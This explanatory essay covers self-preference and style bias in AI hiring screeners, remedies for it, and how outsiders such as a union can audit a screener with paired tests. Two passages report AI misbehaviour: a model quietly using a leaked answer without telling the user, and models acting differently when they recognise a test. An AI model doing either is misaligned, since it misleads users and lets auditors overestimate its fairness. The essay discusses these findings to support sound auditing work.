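Extraction is the weak point. Suppose Ruth writes that she "beat target by a fifth" and Tom's chatbot writes "achieved 120% of target". A poorly built program might fill in Tom's box and leave Ruth's empty, so the style effect would return and be harder to notice. The employer can reduce this risk by making the program copy the words that support each entry and by having a person check the blanks. Some information won't fit any box, such as how Ruth kept a large customer when a competitor undercut her prices.

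A milder version removes only the formatting. Converting every CV to plain text takes away the bullet points that most of Soumik's judges liked so much but leaves the applicants' sentences unchanged.

### Rewriting everything in one style

A model could also rewrite every CV in the same style before the screener reads it. If this worked perfectly, Ruth's and Tom's CVs would differ only in substance.

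In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had model judges compare their own answers to reading-comprehension questions with another model's. The first change they tested was to have a third model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. This made the judges less likely to recognise their own answers and less likely to prefer them when they were wrong. Mistral Small, for example, correctly chose the other model's answer in 34% of such cases, up from 27%.

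Across all questions that paired a right answer with a wrong one, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, with changes ranging from −2.8 to +5.4 percentage points. People who compared the original and altered answers saw no difference in quality.

This would be hard to use in hiring because Mahbub and Feng altered only the judge's own text. An employer doesn't know which CVs the screener's model helped to write, so it would have to alter all of them, and the researchers didn't test that.

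They then had the judge rewrite the rival's entire answer in the judge's own words. Self-preference increased, even though the answers no longer differed in style. The researchers think that the judge, with no style to go on, chose the answer it agreed with, which was its own. This may matter less for CVs, since a screener has no prior opinion about how much Tom sold. It could matter a good deal for research papers, where an AI reviewer may favour the conclusion it would have reached itself.

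Rewriting can also change what a text means. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI editing significantly altered the content and meaning of people's essays. For example, a rewrite might turn "helped to run the Leeds office" into "ran the Leeds office". Even a small shift in tone can change a score. The AI reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested gave papers lower scores when a rewrite made them sound more cautious.

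If a model rewrites every application in the prose the screener prefers, every applicant gets the same bonus, which affects who passes only if there is a fixed pass mark. But if the job involves writing, the rewriting removes the evidence of writing ability that the employer wanted.

### Asking several models

Xu and colleagues' other remedy was a majority vote, in which the original judge and two very small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, each picked a summary. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, this reduced the bias much more than the instruction had. But adding two models that picked at random would also have reduced it.

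Suppose a judge picks the machine-written summary with probability *p*, and two other voters toss coins. A quarter of the time both coins favour the machine's summary and it wins. A quarter of the time both favour the human's and the machine's loses. In the remaining half the coins cancel out and the judge decides. The machine's summary therefore wins with probability

¼ + *p*/2

The bias was 2*p* − 1. It is now 2(¼ + *p*/2) − 1 = *p* − ½, which is exactly half as large.

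| Judge | Bias alone | With the two small models | With two coin-tossers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | 79% | 23% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 29% | 36% |

Two voters choosing at random would therefore have achieved most of the improvement. At least one of the small models may have done little better than chance. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, where one answer in each pair was clearly better, and it picked the better one 51 times. When they showed it two equally good answers and then swapped their order, it hardly ever picked the same answer both times. A model that chooses by position is voting at random if the order is random, as it was in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Judging CV summaries is a different task, but the model is unlikely to be much better at it.

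The real votes reduced the bias somewhat more than coin flips would have. For GPT-4o, the result is roughly what we would expect if each small model independently picked the machine's summary about 45% of the time, so the small models may have slightly preferred the human's summary.

Adding two voters who choose at random halves a sound preference as well as an unsound one. If a screener picks the better candidate 90% of the time, a majority vote between it and two random voters picks that candidate 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues compare the bias before and after each remedy but don't report accuracy alongside it, so we can't tell whether the vote made the screener fairer or just more random. The same doubt applies to their instruction, since a model whose preferences all weakened would also show less bias.

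A committee of good judges can avoid this loss of accuracy. Pombal and colleagues combined the largest models from five families, and the committee was at least as accurate as its individual members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than their variety.

A committee of models helps when its members have different favourites, but it can make things worse when they share one. If five models each pick the machine-written text 80% of the time and their choices are independent, the majority picks it 94% of the time. If they always agree, the vote changes nothing. All five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment favoured GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones, so a committee of them would have countered any preference GPT-4 had for its own text over other models' text, but would not have helped human writers.

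Money is a minor obstacle. Soumik paid about 1.5 cents per judgement for Claude Sonnet 4, including two calls per judgement. At that price, five judgements on each of 141 CVs would cost about $11.

### Changing the model

An employer that runs its own copy of a model can change how the model works. Each layer of a model turns the text into long lists of numbers called *activations*. In *activation steering*, engineers look for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies biased choices, then shift the numbers in the opposite direction.

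Barzdukas and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other companies voted on which summary was better, and the researchers called Llama's preference for its own unjustified when it went against that vote. In one version of the method, they recorded the activations *h* for unbiased and biased choices and subtracted the averages:

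*v* = average *h*(unbiased) − average *h*(biased)

They then added a multiple of *v* to one layer's activations each time the model judged a pair. In the other version, they found a suitable *v* by trial and adjustment, which needed far fewer examples. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples of good and bad choices. The steering results below come from tests with no author labels.

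| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary reversed | Justified choices of its own summary reversed | Correct choices of the rival reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by adjustment | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The 97% does not account for the good decisions lost. Suppose a judge makes 100 choices: 40 justified choices of its own text, 40 correct choices of the rival and 20 unjustified choices of its own, so 80 are right. At these rates, steering by averages would leave about 55 right and steering by adjustment about 61. Only fine-tuning, the most modest of the three remedies, would improve the judge, leaving 82 right. These results come from one small model and one kind of text, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

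Other training methods target style more broadly. They apply to *reward models*, which developers use to score answers when training chatbots. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes training these models on pairs of answers that differ in a stylistic feature, such as padding. This reduced the models' disagreement with people by 6.9% and their lean towards the feature by 10.6%.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, got a larger effect without writing new examples. They measured how much each existing training example pushed a reward model towards or away from style-driven mistakes, reweighted the examples accordingly, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points where style pointed to the wrong answer, and overall accuracy held steady. Accuracy on some safety questions fell, which the researchers traced to a small group of training examples.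 The same example weights also worked on smaller and larger versions of the model.

This is the most promising result for anyone who wants to reduce the style effect without losing accuracy, though the researchers tested answers to questions, not job applications. Few employers could use it, because a firm that rents GPT or Claude over the internet can't access the model's activations or rerun its original training, and so depends on the developer.

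### What developers tell their models

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to evaluate other models, including its own copies and successors, as instructed and without special leniency. Knowingly judging a text leniently because Claude wrote it would go against the spirit of this rule. But the rule is about evaluating AI systems, and Tom's CV is a person's application. It also concerns leniency, so it doesn't obviously cover a model that is too harsh on machine writing.

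A model can be too harsh on its own work. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than the constitution, on answers of equal quality. It firmly preferred its own answer in 19% of pairs and a comparable answer from another model in 42%, the strongest bias against itself among the 20 models. Yet when Pombal and colleagues had the same model check code, it was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. A general warning against leniency might make it stricter with its own code but even harsher on its own answers.

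OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is less specific on this point. Since October 2026 the company has organised it around broad values, and it treats people's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what they want. The model should therefore try to ignore AI use if an employer tells it to, but if the prompt doesn't mention AI use, the employer is relying on the model's judgement about whether it matters.

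Either way, the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the model, makes the most important choices. Here that is the employer, and only it knows whether applicants were allowed to use AI and whether the job requires good writing. It also controls whether the screener sees Tom's disclosure, and it can reject a remedy that makes Ruth's chances fairer only by making every applicant's chances more random.

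## How can an outsider check that a screener ignores authorship?

An outsider can run a *paired test* by giving the screener pairs of submissions that differ only in who wrote them, or only in how their authorship is labelled, and counting how many decisions change. Ruth's trade union could do this if it persuaded the employer to let it run the screener on CVs of the union's choosing.

### Deciding what would count as a failure

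The union should write down the rule it is testing before it sees any results. "The system ignores AI use" is too vague to test. "AI help with wording doesn't change which ten applicants get an interview" is better because it specifies the kind of AI use, the stage and the decision.

The union also needs a tolerance, since few screeners will be exactly neutral. It might accept a screener that picks the machine-edited version of a CV between 45% and 55% of the time when the other version is equally good. If the two sides waited for the results before setting the tolerance, each could choose one that suited it.

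### Preparing the CVs

The union should start with CVs that people wrote before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, as Xu and colleagues did, because newer ones may already contain AI writing. If the old CVs were public, the screener's model may have been trained on them, which could make them unusually familiar to it. Adding new CVs that people write under supervision would show whether this affects the results.

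Two or three chatbots and a paid human editor then each edit every CV without changing the facts. One of the chatbots should run on the same model as the screener. Most experiments on machine-like prose had no human editor, so it is hard to know how much of the preference they found was for edited text in general. If the screener prefers the chatbot's version to the original but not to the editor's, it is probably rewarding clear writing. If it also prefers the chatbot's version to the editor's, and people see no difference in quality, it is favouring machine-like prose.

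People have to check the versions, because chatbots and editors both change meanings by accident. Two checkers can compare each version with a list of the facts in the original and discard any version that adds or loses one. Other readers, who don't know where the versions came from, judge which is better written. Someone should also remove obvious giveaways, including any in file names. Haverals and Martin deleted openings such as "Here is the rewritten version:" from their machine texts.

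Each version should then go through the screener with an AI label, with a no-AI label and with no label. This allows several comparisons:

| What the union compares | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|
| Chatbot's edit and human editor's edit, same label | Style effect |
| Same text with an AI label and a no-AI label | Label effect |
| Edits by the screener's own model and by other models | Self-preference |
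| Same text and same label, run twice | Noise |
| Original CV and a copy with much worse sales figures | The screener responds to substance |

The last comparison is a *positive control*, a change that the screener should react to. If it gives the same score to a salesperson who missed every target and one who beat them all, its indifference to authorship is not reassuring. The authorship label needs a positive control too, in case the screener never receives it. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* used the statement that AI had done all the work on a paper. Every reviewer gave papers lower scores for it, which showed that the reviewers were processing the statements. This makes the lack of a clear effect from milder statements more informative.

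### Running the test

The union should test the screener with the same model, prompt and output format that the employer uses. Different models can give the same documents very different scores. In the same study of AI reviewers, Jev gave 150 papers an average of 8.43 out of 10 and would have accepted 99% of them, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 3.95 and would have accepted 7%. A clean result for one model therefore doesn't show that another ignores authorship, and the union should repeat the test when the employer changes the model.

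If the screener compares CVs in pairs, it should see each pair in both orders. It should also judge every CV at least twice under identical conditions, because some decisions change by chance. When the AI reviewers rated the same paper twice with nothing altered, the two most consistent set-ups gave a different rating in 5% and 6% of cases, and the others in 10% to 38%.

The simulated conference showed that a change in average score is a poor guide to how many decisions change, so the union should also count changed decisions. Suppose 200 CVs pass with the no-AI label, and 30 of them fail when the union switches the label. If 18 of the 200 fail on a second run with the original label, the switch accounts for about 12 of the 30 failures, or 6% of the 200 CVs. The union should also count CVs that pass only after the switch, because a screener that promotes some AI users and demotes others is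 not ignoring authorship, even if the gains and losses cancel out.

Finally, experienced recruiters should judge some of the same pairs without knowing what the test is about. In the unlabeled version of their experiment, Haverals and Martin did not mention AI in the instructions, so that nobody would start looking for it. If recruiters choose the chatbot's version 58% of the time and the screener chooses it 60%, there is little sign of bias.

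Recruiters will often disagree, so the union needs many of their judgements. Even specialists disagree. When two committees at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS independently reviewed 882 papers in 2021, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose the screener has to choose between two equally good versions of each CV, so that a neutral one would pick the machine's version half the time. To detect a win rate that differs from 50% by *d*, the union needs roughly this many pairs:

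*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when the screener is neutral. The 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of catching a real preference, which statisticians call 80% *power*. The 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss.

If the true win rate is 55%, *d* is 0.05 and the union needs 784 pairs. A neutral screener would pick the machine's version about 392 times. The union would report a preference for the machine's version if the count were 420 or more, and the opposite preference if it were 364 or fewer. A screener with a true rate of 55% would pick the machine's version about 431 times on average, but in about one test in five its count would fall below 420.

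Stronger preferences take far fewer pairs to detect. Detecting a win rate of 52% takes 4,900 pairs, which few outsiders will manage, while a win rate of 60% takes 196. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o picked its own edits about 74% of the time, and about 30 pairs would be enough to detect a preference that strong.

The pairs also have to be independent, which in practice means starting from 784 different CVs. If the union used 78 CVs and made ten machine versions of each, it would have 780 comparisons, but those based on the same CV would tend to come out the same way. With *m* comparisons per CV and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the total is worth only

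total / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent comparisons. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 780 are worth about 142. Running the same pair again has the same limitation: it reduces the noise in that pair's result but doesn't add a new applicant.

A test can fail to find a bias without ruling one out. Suppose the screener picks the machine's version in 51% of 100 pairs. The margin of error runs from 41% to 61%, so the screener could have a substantial preference. With the same result in 784 pairs, the margin would run from about 47.5% to 54.5%, which is within the union's tolerance of 45% to 55%. The union would need about 1,050 pairs to have an 80% chance of clearing a perfectly neutral screener this way.

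Most of the money for this check would go to the editors, checkers and recruiters, because the computing is cheap. In the study of AI reviewers, each review covered a whole research paper and cost about 5.8 cents at list prices. At that price, running 784 pairs in both orders would cost about $91.

### One overall result can hide opposite ones

Suppose the union tests 500 pairs of CVs for sales jobs and 500 for engineering jobs. The screener picks the machine's version 60% of the time in sales and 40% in engineering. The overall rate is 50%, so the screener passes, although it is biased in both fields.

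Something like this happened with race in a real hiring system. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants played online games designed by the company pymetrics, whose algorithms then recommended or did not recommend them for each position.

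The researchers used the *impact ratio*, a test from American employment law. It divides the share of a group that the system recommends by the share for the most favoured group. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the gap is too large to be chance. With all positions pooled, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratios were 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants, both well above 0.8. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also pooled the positions and found no problem.

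When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants and 5.3% failed for Asian applicants. About 26% of applications from Black applicants had gone to positions that failed for them. If Black and Asian applicants had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains how an average can hide these failures, since a tool might often recommend Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

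This study shows that the problem with pooled results occurs in practice, but it is about race and games, so it isn't evidence that any screener treats AI writing differently from job to job. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with simulated shortlists, the advantage of machine-written summaries varied a good deal by occupation, which gives some reason to expect the same problem with authorship.

Testing each job separately takes more CVs. To detect a 60% win rate in each of 20 jobs, the union would need 196 pairs per job, or 3,920 in all. It would also get more false alarms, about one on average if the screener were neutral in all 20 jobs.

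Standard corrections exist for this. The study of AI reviewers used Holm's method, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a set of tests at or below 5%. Bommasani and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags. Without that correction, 17.6% of positions would have failed for Black applicants instead of 10.6%.

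An audit of a single employer can miss repeated rejections across employers. In the same data, the algorithms turned down 4% of people who applied to ten positions for all ten, which is more than chance would produce if each decision were independent. The researchers couldn't measure how good these applicants were, so some may have been weak candidates. But if a screener's maker sells it to many firms, an auditor should check whether it keeps rejecting the same people.

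### What the screener gives as its reasons

Marioriyad and colleagues found that the labels that changed models' verdicts hardly ever appear in the models' explanations, so an outsider can't rely on searching a screener's explanations for mentions of AI, although that would be much easier.

Models can fail to mention important influences in other kinds of work too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes programming tasks in which the files already contained the solution. The model used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

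Explanations can still help an auditor decide what to test next. If the screener keeps praising "professional tone", the union could make versions of the CVs that differ only in tone. If an explanation says that a CV seems AI-written, the employer should take it seriously, but the absence of such remarks is little evidence that the screener ignores authorship.

### What developers test themselves

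Anthropic tests for a label effect in its own models. It has Claude grade records of an AI behaving unacceptably, for example by misleading a user. For each record, the prompt attributes the behaviour to Claude in one condition and to a rival company's model in the other. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias in Claude's favour, but the bias was only about 0.1 points out of 10.

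In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a free tool from Anthropic that generates and scores tests of a chosen behaviour. They used it to test for self-preferential bias, among other behaviours. In a typical test, a model picks the best of several similar options, such as abstracts for a paper, and is told that it wrote one of them. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, invents the scenarios and scores the answers for self-preference from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counting as biased.

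Of the four Claude models studied in detail, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased, as Anthropic had also found with a different test. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less self-preference when it was allowed to reason for longer. This was because it more often pointed out the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than because it chose more evenly. A CV that the screener declines to judge still needs a decision, so an auditor should count refusals separately.

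Bloom's results depend partly on its setup. The ranking of the Claude models was fairly stable when the researchers changed the number of examples or the length of the conversation, but Sonnet 4 and the two Opus models shifted considerably when Opus 4.1 spent more or less time reasoning about the tests. Using one Claude model to judge whether others favour themselves is also slightly awkward. Opus 4.1's scores agreed well with people's on 40 conversations (a correlation of 0.86), but those conversations covered 12 behaviours.

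The bigger drawback for the union is that Bloom normally writes new scenarios each time. Gupta and colleagues warn that it can't guarantee that two test cases will differ by exactly one word, as a paired test requires. The union could have Bloom run fixed prompts in single exchanges instead, but would still have to supply the matched CVs.

Outsiders have run similar tests. *The Quiet Bundling* describes about 3,600 decisions by two AI programming assistants, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. In code reviews, neither assistant rated its own company's code more favourably.

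These tests only check whether a model favours itself or its maker, so a model could pass them all and still rank Tom's chatbot-edited CV above Ruth's.

### Screeners that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Gupta and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to show less self-preference the more it seemed to know it was being tested. When they removed conversations that were unrealistic, invalid or strongly test-aware, the measured bias rose slightly. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an obvious audit could make a screener look a little fairer than it is.

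Newer models seem to be more alert to tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) cites figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the company's automated behaviour tests, an analysis of the model's internal workings suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. As cheema points out, the published results don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so we can't just subtract the effect from an audit's results.

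The union should make its test less obvious by mixing its CVs with ordinary ones, leaving out any mention of bias, and keeping two versions of the same CV out of a single batch unless the screener normally compares CVs side by side. It could also run some pairs with a note saying "this is a fairness audit". If the note changes the result, the screener probably reacts to signs that it is being tested, and the union should put more weight on checks of the live system.

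### Checking a screener in use

The most realistic check is to submit test applications the way ordinary applicants do. In the largest study of this kind, the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021 to look for discrimination by race, sex and other traits. A union could do the same with AI-edited and human-edited CVs, assigning the versions to employers at random.

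Sending invented applications needs no permission, and nothing about them marks them as a test. But it takes many applications. Employers in that study called back roughly 24% of applicants. If AI editing lowered the rate to 22%, the union would need about 6,900 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Callbacks also depend on recruiters, not just the screener. Invented applicants waste employers' time, which is hard to justify when the employer would agree to a test.

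If the employer agrees, the union can plant test CVs among the real applications and see the screener's scores directly. The employer removes the test CVs before a recruiter spends time on them. A few dozen a month would be enough to spot a large change after a model update, but not a small one.

An auditor can recheck real decisions if the employer keeps logs. For each application, the log should include the CV, any label, the full prompt, the model version, the score and the final decision. The auditor can then change the label and run the application again. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics do something similar, by scoring a sample of applicants against hundreds of algorithms for jobs they had never applied for. That worked because those algorithms always give the same answer to the same input. A language model may give different answers, so the auditor would need several runs. The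 developer may also have withdrawn the version the employer used.

Appeals are useful to the people who make them, but they are a poor way to measure bias because applicants are unlikely to appeal if they don't know their prose was the problem. An employer that relies on appeals to find faults should also have a recruiter review a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing the scores or labels. If the recruiter would have interviewed 20% of the rejected applicants with an AI label and only 5% of the others, some applicants are probably missing out on interviews because of the label.

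### Does the law require any of this?

No law in force appears to require an employer to test whether its screener ignores authorship. New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary, but the audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, not by authorship. A screener could reject every CV that sounds human and still satisfy the law if it did so evenly across those groups.

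Even for race, the law may miss a lot. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's official example of how to calculate the ratios seems to merge data from different positions and employers, the same kind of merging that hid the problems at pymetrics. They also cite research suggesting that the law has had limited effect because employers have wide freedom to decide that it doesn't apply to them.

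The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to look for biases in their data that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and employers will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The logs would help an auditor, but the Act doesn't require a test for bias against people who write without AI, because writing without AI is not a characteristic that discrimination law protects. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

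A penalty for AI editing could still lead to a discrimination claim if it fell mostly on people of one national origin. American law has long allowed claims over rules that look neutral but hurt one group, although a 2025 executive order has put such claims in doubt.

How much of the liability falls on the screener's maker is also unsettled. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes the case of Derek Mobley, who says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies using software from Workday. The judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer. Sarah Bana, a researcher on the pymetrics study, nevertheless told Dunham that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor".

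An employer therefore has its own reasons to want a paired test, and it doesn't have to wait for a law. When it buys a screener, it can require in the contract that outsiders be allowed to run matched CVs through the system, that the seller announce every model change, and that the logs record the screener's input.
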